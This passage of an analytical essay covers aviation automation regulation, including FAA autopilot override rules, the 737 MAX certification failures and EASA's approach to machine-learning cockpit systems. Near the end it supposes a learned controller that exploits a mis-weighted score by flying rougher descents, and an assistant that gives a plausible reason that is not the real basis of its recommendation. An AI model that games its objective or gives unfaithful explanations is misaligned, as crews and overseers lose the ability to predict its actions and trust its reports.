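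The current text in the eCFR forbids the autopilot to create a "potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. The FAA deliberately left the term open because it could not list every dangerous configuration of future airplanes, but it explained that the hazard may depend on a further event, such as the pilot suddenly letting go of the column.

FAA guidance gives manufacturers two ways to comply. In the first, the autopilot disengages when the pilot pushes hard enough to show an intention to overpower it. On some aircraft types, a force of 25 pounds (about 11 kg) has been enough outside the approach. The FAA accepts higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid unwanted disconnections. Because a pilot might then push for a long time just below the threshold, the automatic trim should not work against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion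 once the autopilot disengages. In the second design, the autopilot stays engaged, but neither a sustained push nor a sudden release may create a hazard.

The rule also limits the disturbance when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a "minor transient", which means a slight increase in workload or some physical discomfort. In severe weather or after a failure, the rule allows a larger disturbance, which may cause non-fatal injuries, as long as recovery does not take exceptional skill or strength. The FAA classed overrides as normal events, so the stricter limit applies to them. One member of the working group objected that people might then regard overriding as a normal way to switch off the autopilot. The FAA clarified its wording but kept the stricter limit.

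After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a visual and an audible warning distinct from all others in the cockpit. Europe already required this, and American manufacturers were providing a warning under another rule. When the autothrust disengages, a less urgent caution is enough.

These requirements directly address the mechanism of the Nagoya accident. Under them, as the first officer pushed, either the autopilot would have disconnected with a warning or the stabilizer would have stayed within limits that he could safely counter. The crew would still have had to understand why the airplane was in go-around mode. For this, the rule requires the display to show active modes and armed modes (those that will engage when their conditions are met), including changes the system makes by itself.

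However, the guidance also allows a weaker form of compliance, in which a manufacturer handles some override disturbances with an alert and a crew procedure instead of a design change. The 1996 team had criticized this kind of substitution.

The new rule also requires protection against unsafe speeds, which addresses the team's finding that some autopilots would fly an airplane below its stall warning speed. The FAA considered requiring protection against steep banks and other extremes, but rejected it as too costly for the benefit, since speed was the main factor in the accidents. It left the FMS out of the rule because including it would have gone beyond the working group's assignment and delayed the rule. The team had also wanted the revision to cover the number and complexity of modes, but the rule covers how the cockpit displays modes and doesn't limit their number.

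The FAA calculated in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) that the final rule would pay for itself if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, but conceded that it could not be sure the changes would have prevented the earlier accidents. The document's account of the rule's origins wrongly attributes safety recommendation A-92-035 to the Nagoya crash, which happened two years after the recommendation. That recommendation concerned autopilot failures too slow for pilots to feel, which fits the Evergreen 747 that rolled past 90 degrees in 1991 much better.

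The rule applies to new designs and to some changes in existing ones. An airline that replaces an old analog autopilot with a digital one can usually follow the earlier rule, because the FAA does not consider that change significant. Adding automatic landing for the first time would be significant.

### The rule on equipment for the crew

Section 25.1302 is broader and requires the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely do every task the equipment is meant for, using each system alone and in combination with the others. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) contains the final text, which closely follows the European rule CS 25.1302 of 2006. The table matches the clauses of Section 25.1302 and the most relevant clauses of the autopilot rule to Billings's principles and to observability and directability.

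| Clause | Requirement | Corresponding idea |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1302(a) | Controls and information for all the tasks | The pilot is informed |
| 25.1302(b) | Clear, accessible controls and information, and awareness of the effects of the crew's own actions | Observability |
| 25.1302(c)(1) | Predictable and unambiguous behavior | Predictability |
| 25.1302(c)(2) | Means to intervene in a way that suits the task | The pilot is in command; directability |
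| 25.1302(d) | Means to manage foreseeable errors, as far as practicable | Error tolerance |
| 25.1329(i) | Display of active and armed modes and of mode changes | The pilot can monitor the automation; observability |
| 25.1329(l) and (m) | No hazard when the crew overrides the autopilot or autothrust | The pilot is in command; subordination |

The recommendations match the rules less closely than the table suggests. Woods and Sarter wanted pilots to be able to redirect automation without losing the rest of its help. A cockpit that offers only an off switch might satisfy the clause on intervention, if the regulator agrees that switching off suits the task. The clause on error covers a crew's mistake in ignoring a valid alert because it looks like a false one, but excludes slips in manual flying and deliberate harm.

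Billings's first corollary, that the pilot must be involved, did not become a rule. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to promote designs that keep crews active instead of leaving them to monitor. The FAA declined because requiring involvement in every system could significantly increase crew workload. It agreed only that crews should be able to understand the situation, detect failures and decide whether to intervene. The FAA's objection to a universal requirement is reasonable, but it did not require involvement even in selected systems.

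Several other ideas became rules only in part. Terrain warning equipment monitors the pilot, but only for one hazard. Armed modes show the pilot what the automation is set to do next, but neither of the two sections requires the automation to recognize the pilot's intentions. They also don't require automation to explain its actions, wait for the pilot's consent, or let the pilot override a hard limit.

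Manufacturers mostly supported the new rule, but some doubted that anyone could apply it consistently. Cessna called the rule's criteria highly subjective and expected regulators to disagree about them. The FAA replied that disagreement came from a lack of criteria, and that experience would refine the methods.

The FAA also concluded that the rule would add no costs or safety benefits, because manufacturers already met the European version or intended to. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, commented that very few applicants had truly complied with the European version. If Garmin was right, both the costs and the benefits could be larger than the FAA assumed.

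### How the 737 MAX was certified

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a type certificate that dated from 1967. Under section 21.101, the changed product rule, changed parts and the parts they affect generally have to meet current rules. There are exceptions for changes that are not significant and for rules that would be impractical to meet. Unaffected parts can stay under older rules.

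MCAS came from such a change. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the new engines' size and position altered the airplane's handling, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

After the two accidents, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule. It also found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects or human factors.

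The angle-of-attack sensors show how this could happen. Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, even though they affected MCAS, as both accidents showed. JATR recommended that reviews also cover areas that affect the changed system.

Section 25.1302 should have been another safeguard. It took effect a year after Boeing applied for certification, but the type certificate data sheet listed it without exceptions. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had nevertheless applied it only partially. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, so nobody assessed MCAS against the rule or designed a human factors test for it. The newest rule on cockpit alerts also applied only in part.

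The wording of both rules made MCAS easier to miss. Section 25.1302 covers equipment meant for the crew's use, and a manufacturer could argue that pilots do not use software that runs in the background. The override clause in 25.1329 mentions only the autopilot, while MCAS worked with the autopilot off. The FAA had rewritten that rule partly to prevent the stabilizer and elevator from opposing each other, but MCAS, which the clause did not cover, caused the same conflict.

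JATR's most specific criticism was about how quickly pilots were assumed to respond. FAA guidance for flight tests often allowed one second for a pilot to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. A crew that took ten seconds would face more than twice as much movement.

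The three-second figure dated back decades, and JATR found no studies to support it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even to respond to events they expected. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots sometimes took minutes. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. A separate test of how the airplane handled when out of trim used three seconds of stabilizer movement at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees. MCAS would have moved the stabilizer 0.8 degrees in that time.

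Information about MCAS was also scattered. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without consistently updating its safety analyses. It removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training lacked complete information about the system. JATR believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a formal review, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. JATR made this judgment after two accidents, but the unusual use of the stabilizer was visible before them.

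### The law of 2020 and later changes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. This closes the gap that had let much of the information about MCAS go unreported to the FAA. The law also stops the FAA from delegating approval of critical new design features to a manufacturer's staff until the agency has checked their underlying assumptions about human behavior. It directed the FAA to improve how it certifies changed models.

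Another provision set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew alerting system. Two more versions of the 737 MAX were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the angle-of-attack system and give crews a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings across the MAX fleet. The exemption kept the MAX cockpits alike, which helps pilots who fly more than one version, but it also preserved an older alerting design.

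In August 2024, the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, which analyze how equipment can fail and what would follow. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had urged the FAA to act quickly because an advisory group had recommended the change in 2001. As of June 2026, the published autopilot rule was still the version adopted in 2006, and its override clauses named only the autopilot and autothrust.

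### What compliance proves

Compliance with the override clause is evidence about the design itself, because a test pilot can push on the column, watch the stabilizer and see what happens when the autopilot disconnects. The result depends little on anyone's theory of human-centered automation. Compliance is weaker evidence if an alert and procedure were accepted in place of a design change.

Compliance with section 25.1302 is mainly evidence that the manufacturer evaluated the cockpit by methods the regulator accepted. Its value depends on which systems the manufacturer included, how it expected pilots to react and who took part in the tests. For MCAS, the certificate did not even show that an evaluation had taken place. Some Boeing engineers who spoke with JATR emphasized individual requirements when they described their work, and did not necessarily show that they understood the safety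 reasons behind them.

JATR recommended that manufacturers justify and validate the reaction time they assume for each failure, taking into account everything else happening in the cockpit. Test pilots would then wait that long before starting to recover. If manufacturers measured those times with ordinary airline crews who did not expect the failure, compliance would be much better evidence of how people and automation perform together. It would still not show that a cockpit keeps its pilots involved, because the FAA has never required that.

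## Did cockpits and airline practice change?

New rules affect everyday flying slowly, because most airliners in service at any time were approved under older ones. The best evidence of what crews deal with in practice is PARC/CAST's 2013 report. The group found that mode confusion and FMS programming errors had continued since 1996, although airline flying had become safer than ever.

### How the 2013 study worked

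The group studied 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, all since the 1996 report. It read 734 confidential reports that pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System up to 2007. It also obtained results from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers in the cockpit recorded what the crew did. It interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organization.

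Group members coded each accident, incident and confidential report on an online form. The form listed the systems involved, problems with design or training, threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. A late runway change is a threat, typing in the wrong runway is an error, and an airplane off its route is in an undesired state. The coders recorded the causes that investigators or the reporting pilots had given, without reinvestigating the events.

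| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | Confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots were out of the control loop | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| The automation was too complex | 12% | 35% | 6% |

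The columns differ partly because different people wrote the reports. Pilots mentioned unexpected behavior by the automation in 38% of their reports but a gap in their own understanding in only 5%. Investigators found such gaps in about a third of the accidents. Pilots can describe a surprise without knowing what they failed to understand, as some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator discovered.

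With only 26 accidents, each one counts for almost four percentage points. The group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path, so the finding that pilots were out of the loop in 54% of them does not apply to all airline accidents. Investigators judged afterwards that the pilots were out of the loop, knowing that the crew had not taken over in time. Nobody counted how often pilots are out of the loop on flights that end normally.

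The figure for mode selection errors is the least reliable. PARC/CAST reports them in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven, but says in an appendix that it identified only two. It adds that investigators may lack the data to detect such errors, so both numbers could be too low.

Sixty percent of the confidential reports included an error in using the flight management computer, most often a programming error. But the group had selected reports about flight path systems, and pilots choose what to report. Local events also affected the totals. Reports of airplanes off their lateral route peaked around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new departure routes.

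Pilots failed to cross-check each other's entries and actions in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share on observed normal flights. Equipment malfunctions occurred on about 20% of the observed flights but were a factor in only 15% of the accidents. This suggests that a missed cross-check is more dangerous than a typical equipment fault, although investigators search for errors more thoroughly than a cockpit observer can.

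### Modes, programming and reliance

After 1996, many airlines emphasized modes more in training, and some had their crews call out every mode change. Judging from the observers' notes, this was only a partial remedy, because crews who called out and cross-checked their modes correctly still became confused. The crews who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what a mode would do and briefed each other more fully than the procedures required. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasized modes so much that pilots paid too little attention to the flight path.

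Pilots also continued to rely on the automation for too long. In October 2004 the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode and arrived there in what the NTSB called a "critically low energy state". The airplane crashed near Jefferson City, Missouri. The 1996 team had warned that an autopilot could hold the rate of climb while the speed dropped.

PARC/CAST attributed the reliance to dependable equipment, airline policies that favored automation, and pilots' doubts about their own flying. Over 60% of the accidents involved an error in manual flying. Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few had direct evidence because airlines seldom measure these skills.

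Pilots still took a long time to learn the FMS. In a Boeing survey that PARC/CAST cites, 61% of pilots repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the FMS during their first six months on their current airplane. About 62% needed three to twelve months of airline flying to become comfortable with it, not much less than the year Abbott reported in the 1990s.

Cross-checking should catch programming errors, but the FMS's reliability weakens it. Observers found that a skipped check rarely had any consequence, so crews came to think skipping was safe. One airline called the problem a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. Observers rated some crews as outstanding simply for following the procedures, which implies that many crews did not. Wrong entries are rare but can be dangerous. In 2009 an Emirates A340 struck its tail on takeoff from Melbourne after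 someone entered the wrong weight.

### The risks pilots absorb

PARC/CAST's first finding was that pilots routinely deal with risks the rest of the system leaves to them, and that the system depends on this. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of the observed flights. Only about one flight in ten was flown as originally entered in the FMS. The group attributes this figure to the observed flights in one place and to a single airline in another. Some holding patterns stored in FMS databases were wrong, and pilots had to check them against a chart. Regulators sometimes approve less precise equipment, assuming pilots will make up for its limits.

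Sometimes pilots have no procedure to follow. In 2005, the flight computers of a Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth used data from an accelerometer that the system had already identified as faulty, and the airplane pitched up and down. Its manuals contained no specific instructions for this situation, but the crew landed safely.

These cases support Billings's claim that people can handle failures no designer foresaw. But the industry still collects very little data on what crews do well, so a designer who looks only at accident reports could remove a task that seems to cause errors without realizing how often it prevents them.

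### What changed

Some newer airplanes show the selected targets and modes only on the main flight display, so that pilots look at what the automation is doing instead of at the panel where they set it. Boeing began to offer a side view of the flight path on the 737 in the early 2000s, and Airbus built one into the A380. Woods and Sarter had wanted this kind of display for vertical navigation.

Terrain warning probably made the clearest difference. According to PARC/CAST, mandatory terrain warning equipment and approaches with vertical guidance have significantly reduced the risk of flying an airplane under control into the ground.

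More airlines put their automation policies in writing, but the policies varied widely, even among airlines flying the same type of airplane. Some airlines left the choice to the pilot, while others required pilots to use as much automation as circumstances allowed. In *Smoothing Automation's Path* (Werfelman, 2012), an EASA official called for specific guidelines on how much pilots should rely on automation.

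PARC/CAST recommended that airlines base their policies on the flight path instead. Pilots would always be responsible for the path, with automation as one of their tools, and the policy would identify suitable times to fly by hand. It would also encourage crews to tell a controller "unable" when a clearance came too late to follow safely. The group was wary of telling confused crews to switch off all the automation, since in some airplanes it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the autothrust on.

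In 2022 the FAA issued an advisory circular on flight path management that treats manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of the same job. Airlines do not have to follow an advisory circular, so its publication is not evidence that crews now fly differently.

Training before pilots reach an airline is also uneven. *Investigating Young Pilots’ Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* (Bender and Hayden, 2025) reports interviews with four instructors and seven student pilots, mostly from one American university. The instructors disagreed about how many hours to spend on automation, and students described the teaching as inconsistent. Six of the seven students said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they had trouble with it. The 1996 team had found airline crews doing the opposite, but students’ interview answers are weak evidence of what airline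 pilots would do in an emergency.

### What stayed the same

Manufacturers still use different modes, panels and software. Some airlines had several combinations of flight management system and software on a single type of airplane, so a crew could meet different versions in one day and carry over a habit that was wrong for the next flight. Some airlines standardized their equipment or assigned dedicated crews to the unusual airplanes. Others found that suppliers no longer supported the old versions and that replacing them was expensive.

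The differences also affect air traffic control. Two airplanes with different FMS software can fly the same programmed turn along different paths, which makes it harder for controllers to keep traffic apart. PARC/CAST wanted these paths to match, but it warned that complete standardization could hold back better technology.

Added equipment made cockpits more complex. Airlines often fit old airplanes with new devices that may not follow the original maker's design philosophy. In newer airplanes, systems share so much data that a fault's effects may appear far from its cause. Pilots could also misunderstand portable computers. When a Southwest 737 ran off a runway in Chicago in 2005, its pilots had not fully understood the assumptions behind their laptop's landing distance calculation. The NTSB then recommended that such devices clearly display their critical assumptions.

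### How designers use the guidelines

By 2013 the larger manufacturers had brought human factors specialists into every stage of design. Some smaller ones called them in only for special projects, or relied on a test pilot or the electronics supplier. Some airlines reported that a manufacturer could not explain the design philosophy of the airplane's electronics and had referred them to the supplier. Billings had published his guidelines 22 years earlier, but manufacturers often asked the group, "where do we go for the best guidance?"

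Guidance is now easier to find. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, which aims to apply aviation's experience to self-driving vehicles, includes a review of automation guidelines. Bender and Hayden cite guidance by Smith and colleagues (2025) on artificial intelligence in FAA systems as an example of the growing number of research-based guidelines. They also cite a 2024 conference paper by Ladurini and colleagues, *Reducing workload: A double-edged sword*, for the claim that design teams are working to apply such guidelines. They do not say which guidelines the teams use or whether any design changed as a result.

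In Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, Ribbit, which builds autonomous autopilots, adapts guiding questions from a 1980 report for today's manufacturers and operators. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, a 2025 dissertation from Delft, applies the joint-systems approach to design. It argues that automation for smaller crews should improve the performance of people and machine together, because simply giving the machine more tasks could worsen automation's known side effects. These examples show that some designers and researchers take the ideas seriously, but not how common this is among manufacturers.

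### Why adoption was partial

*Future Flight Decks* (Arbuckle, Abbott and colleagues, 1998) gives the most detailed explanation. It distinguishes requirements, which a design must meet, from objectives, which it meets if practical. Manufacturers often treated human-centered improvements as objectives, but similarity to an earlier cockpit could be a requirement, because airlines wanted pilots to fly both models under the same license rating. Similarity also made approval less risky, since regulators used earlier designs as precedents. Manufacturers would therefore usually reject an improvement that required a very different cockpit.

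The long life of airplanes adds to the delay. Arbuckle and colleagues estimated that a model might stay in production for 15 years and each airplane might fly for 30, so a cockpit design could remain in use for 45 years. They estimated that computer technology stayed useful for about three years. They also suspected that manufacturers avoided major changes because these might look like an admission that the current product was weak.

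Vague principles help explain why small manufacturers were unsure what to do and why airlines could not agree on mode callouts. They do not explain the FMS keypad or the differences between panels, because Billings had asked quite clearly for an FMS that explains why it rejects an entry, and a request to put a switch in the same place is easy to understand. Derivative designs and cost better explain these failures. Terrain warning also cost money and had to fit old airplanes, but it addressed one well-defined hazard and regulators required it.

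In 1998 Arbuckle and colleagues argued for new designs because the accident rate had been flat for about 20 years. At that rate, the expected growth in traffic would have meant almost one destroyed airliner a week by 2015. By 2013 the rate had fallen so far that PARC/CAST considered further safety spending very hard to justify by its benefits. The low rate helps explain why the remaining problems attract little money, but it cannot explain why manufacturers moved slowly in the 1990s.

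Much of this account comes from the same few people. Abbott helped lead the 1996 team and the 2013 group and helped write the 1998 paper, while Woods and Sarter advised the 1996 team and belonged to the 2013 group. Agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be. However, the 2013 group also included people from Boeing, Airbus, airlines and a pilots' union, who had less reason to share the researchers' views.

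### Who gets credit for the safety record?

The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* attributes aviation's low crash rate to its use of human factors research. At the other extreme, Lutat, a Boeing 777 captain, argues in the 2024 column *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work* that the weaknesses of pilots and technology are as prevalent as they were before advanced flight guidance. Neither piece gives enough evidence for such a broad claim.

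The fatality rate of American commercial aviation fell by 83% in the decade or so to 2007, according to the government and industry team that had set out in 1998 to reduce it by 80%. PARC/CAST lists many reasons for the improvement, including more reliable engines, better procedures, teamwork training, better simulators, collision and terrain warnings, envelope protection and shared safety data. Flying evidently became much safer even though mode confusion continued, though it may have become less frequent.

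Even some of the helpful cockpit equipment predates Billings's principles or conflicts with them. Terrain warning fits his idea that automation should monitor the pilot, but American airliners had to carry an earlier form of it from the 1970s, long before he wrote. Envelope protection with hard limits conflicts with his view that pilots should be able to exceed normal limits in an emergency.

The principles most plausibly deserve credit for specific design fixes, such as an autopilot that disconnects when a pilot pushes against it, because investigators know how the older design contributed to an accident. Measuring their wider effect would require comparing similar crews in cockpits that differ only in whether they follow the principles. Because accidents are now so rare, the comparison would have to count errors and late recoveries instead.

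## Do the principles hold for systems that learn from data?

Billings wrote his principles for software in which engineers had specified each response. The MD-11's hydraulic controller shuts off two pumps when fluid is low because someone wrote that rule, and the pilot's manual can include it. To build a learned system, an engineer chooses a model with many adjustable numbers and lets a training procedure set them. In supervised learning, the procedure compares the model's outputs with correct answers, such as people's markings of other aircraft in photographs, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model runs in a simulator, and the procedure adjusts it toward actions that earn a higher score. Both methods produce numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

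### Learned systems in 2026

The AI now nearing use in airliner cockpits mostly advises pilots. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September. The software helps a crew organize information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning.

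Learned systems that control aircraft have flown mainly in military tests. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA tested learned controllers on the X-62A, an experimental aircraft based on the F-16. The controllers flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, while safety pilots in the X-62A were ready to switch the controllers off. For civil aircraft, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds that learned flight control and collision avoidance have great potential, but that it is uncertain how to certify them.

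EASA sorts such systems by how much authority they have. The table follows its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which is also the source of the examples.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The pilot, with better information | Visual detection of other traffic |
| 1B | The pilot, with suggestions from the system | Choice of a diversion route |
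| 2A | The system does tasks assigned beforehand, and the pilot can override it at any time | Setting up the airplane for the approach |
| 2B | Pilot and system share the work and can divide it differently in flight | Virtual copilot for a single pilot |
| 3A | The system, with a person who steps in only when needed | One person managing several drones |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight |

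FOR-DEC AI would fit Level 1B. Kaliardos's objection to levels of automation also applies to these levels, since one label can cover functions that differ greatly. EASA reduces the problem by asking the manufacturer to work out what explanation each relevant output needs, whatever the level of the whole system.

### Command and involvement

Of Billings's principles, the pilot's command depends least on whether the software was learned or hand-written. A switch that disconnects a learned controller from the elevator works whatever the controller is computing, and engineers can also limit the controller's commands. The principle holds through Level 2, where EASA requires that the pilot can oversee and override the system and holds the pilot accountable. At Level 3A nobody oversees the system continuously, and at Level 3B there is no pilot to be in command, so by Billings's definition the automation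 is no longer human-centered. EASA concedes that it will have to reconsider accountability for Level 3. Outside aviation, Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own AI models restates the principle that automation is subordinate to people. The draft requires the models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Involvement is harder to preserve. Billings could assume that automation would mostly take over routine control and leave planning and diagnosis to the crew, but a learned assistant can also take over part of the planning. Some airlines teach a checklist for decisions in flight called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Crews come to understand a problem by gathering the facts and comparing the options. If software does that work, the pilot still makes the decision but may have little basis for disagreeing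 with the recommendation. Billings similarly feared that management by consent would turn into approval out of habit.

The principle therefore needs to be more specific. For example, when there is time, the crew could name their preferred airport before the software shows its recommendation. Researchers could use simulator trials to test whether crews then catch more bad recommendations and whether the extra step takes too long. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

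### Information and monitoring

Billings wanted automation to explain its actions. Software written by programmers can do this by showing the rule it followed. A learned model has no such rule to show, so engineers have to add a method for generating explanations, and an explanation can be wrong even when the recommendation is right.

Suppose an airplane has a brake failure and needs the longer runway at the farther of two airports. An assistant recommends the nearer airport and gives good weather as the reason, but its output depended mostly on how often crews in the training data had chosen that airport. The pilot checks the weather, finds that it is good and accepts. Knowing the true reason would have made the pilot suspicious. A language model's explanation can have the same problem, however fluent it is, because the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe how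 it reached the recommendation.

The pilot must still be informed, but the manufacturer has to show that the explanations are true as well as clear. Billings's warning about too much information still applies. EASA wants short explanations when time is critical and fuller ones when workload is low.

Monitoring a learned system is different because the system can be wrong while every part of it works. A traffic detector trained mostly on summer daylight might miss an airplane against snow in low sun. The camera and processor would pass their self-tests, and the pilot would see the same empty display as when there is no traffic. Billings's rule that automation should never fail silently is much harder to meet for this kind of error than for a broken pump.

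Engineers can add a monitor that checks whether current conditions match those for which they developed the model. The monitor has to check combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately, because the training data may include snow and low sun but never both at once. Pilots can't do this check themselves because they don't know what was in the data. The principle therefore has to change so that software checks for unfamiliar conditions and the pilot responds to its warnings. The monitor can fail too, so Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails also applies to it.

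### Predictability

Billings wanted pilots to treat any unexpected behavior as a malfunction. That test was already unreliable with hand-written software, but engineers could later find the rule that caused a surprise and put it in the manual. With a learned system, they may be unable to tell which other situations would cause the same surprise.

Once training has stopped, many of the models that would recognize objects or fly an airplane can give the same output every time they receive the same input. For these models, it is misleading to describe AI software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", as the European standards organization EUROCAE does on its *WG-114* page. However, two situations that look alike to a pilot may produce different outputs, and the pilot has no rule that would show where the behavior changes.

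A controller trained by reinforcement learning may also find an efficient maneuver that no instructor has taught. The principle as Billings stated it fails for such systems, because a pilot who followed his advice would disconnect the controller and lose the benefit, while a pilot who got used to these surprises might tolerate a real fault.

Designers can still make the narrower promise that the system will stay within stated limits and announce important actions in advance. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because lowering the gear changes the airplane's performance. EASA also counts on "latent explainability," in which pilots use their training to work out the system's reasons themselves. This is less convincing, because it requires a mental model of the system, which is hard to form when the system's behavior is learned.

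Billings thought decision-making systems should probably not adapt, and regulators have so far agreed. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's current proposal does not permit certified systems to keep learning in service. Developers have to retrain them on the ground and introduce each new version as a documented change. A pilot's experience with the system therefore stays valid between updates. But retraining can alter a model's behavior in many situations at once, so a short note about the changes may not be enough.

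### The pilot's state and intentions

Learning could help most with Billings's requirement that automation monitor the pilot. A model trained on eye movements, speech and control inputs might avoid a mistake like Autoland's near Denver, because it could use much more evidence than a timer that waits for a button press. EASA wants Level 2 systems to maintain a picture of the situation that includes the user's state. It calls this picture a "situation representation" to avoid personifying the machine, but in the same document it predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates".

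Such a model would still make mistakes, and incapacitation is rare. Suppose it affects one flight in 100,000, and the model never misses a case but raises a false alarm on one flight in 10,000. About ten out of eleven alarms would then be false. This supports Billings's preference for software that questions the pilot before it acts. Developers would also have few recordings of pilots who really were incapacitated, and would need a lot of data from healthy ones. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with their collective consent and never to punish them. The principle still holds, and learning makes it easier to meet if pilots accept being recorded.

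In 1991 Billings noted that the MD-11 already tried to infer its pilots' intentions in some phases of flight and adjusted the airplane and engines to suit the recommended procedure. A learned model could combine more clues. For example, it might detect from the radio calls and the crew's preparations that they expect one runway while the FMS is set for another. But a model trained on ordinary flights learns what crews ordinarily want, and Billings thought that knowing the pilot's intent mattered most in emergencies. In an emergency the crew may want something unusual, and the training data contain few examples. A pilot can avoid some of this guesswork by telling the system the goal directly.

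It also becomes harder for the pilot to know what the machine intends. The FMS stores a route, which the map can display. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may choose an action at each moment and have no stored plan to show, unless its engineers make it produce one. The score it learned to maximize is also only a stand-in for what the engineers wanted. If the score rewarded a quick arrival too heavily, the controller could fly a rougher descent to arrive sooner, and the crew would learn this only from its behavior. To share its intent, the system therefore has to produce a plan that the pilot can inspect, and then follow that plan.

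### What regulators ask

As of September 2026, EASA had no final rules for machine learning. According to its 2023 roadmap, EASA has applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design when the existing rules don't cover a new feature. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. It wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

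EASA published a further draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The 2024 version is more useful to compare with Billings because its human factors objectives cover systems that still have a pilot. The table pairs his principles with the closest of those objectives.

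| Billings's principle | What EASA asks of the manufacturer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot is in command | Full oversight and override through Level 2 | Whether the pilot will know when to override |
| The pilot is involved | A request for the pilot's cross-check where procedures call for one | How much involvement is enough |
| The pilot is informed | Clear, relevant and valid explanations, with more detail on request | How to prove that an explanation is valid |
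| The pilot can monitor the automation | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions, and training in how to respond | How reliably software can recognize unfamiliar conditions |
| The automation is predictable | Advance information about actions that affect the flight | What to do when there is no time for it |
| The automation monitors the pilot | A representation of the situation that includes the pilot's state | When the system may act on it |
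| Each knows the other's intent | A shared picture of the situation, which the pilot can correct | How the system should handle unusual intentions |

The involvement row again shows the weakest support. A cross-check keeps the pilot aware of a decision, but EASA asks for one only where procedures already require validation. In 2013, the FAA similarly declined to make involvement a general requirement.

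EASA also limits what learned software may do. Aviation software has an assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the airplane, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. For now, EASA will accept supervised learning only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning, in which the training data don't include correct answers, only at level D. This excludes a learned replacement for flight control computers like those of the A330. EASA set these limits because experience is limited and some methods of showing compliance at the highest levels don't exist yet.

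Testing alone cannot fill that gap. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous running. Conventional software has the same problem, which is why engineers trace its code back to written requirements. A trained model has no individual rules to trace, so EASA asks instead for evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model performs on data it has not seen.

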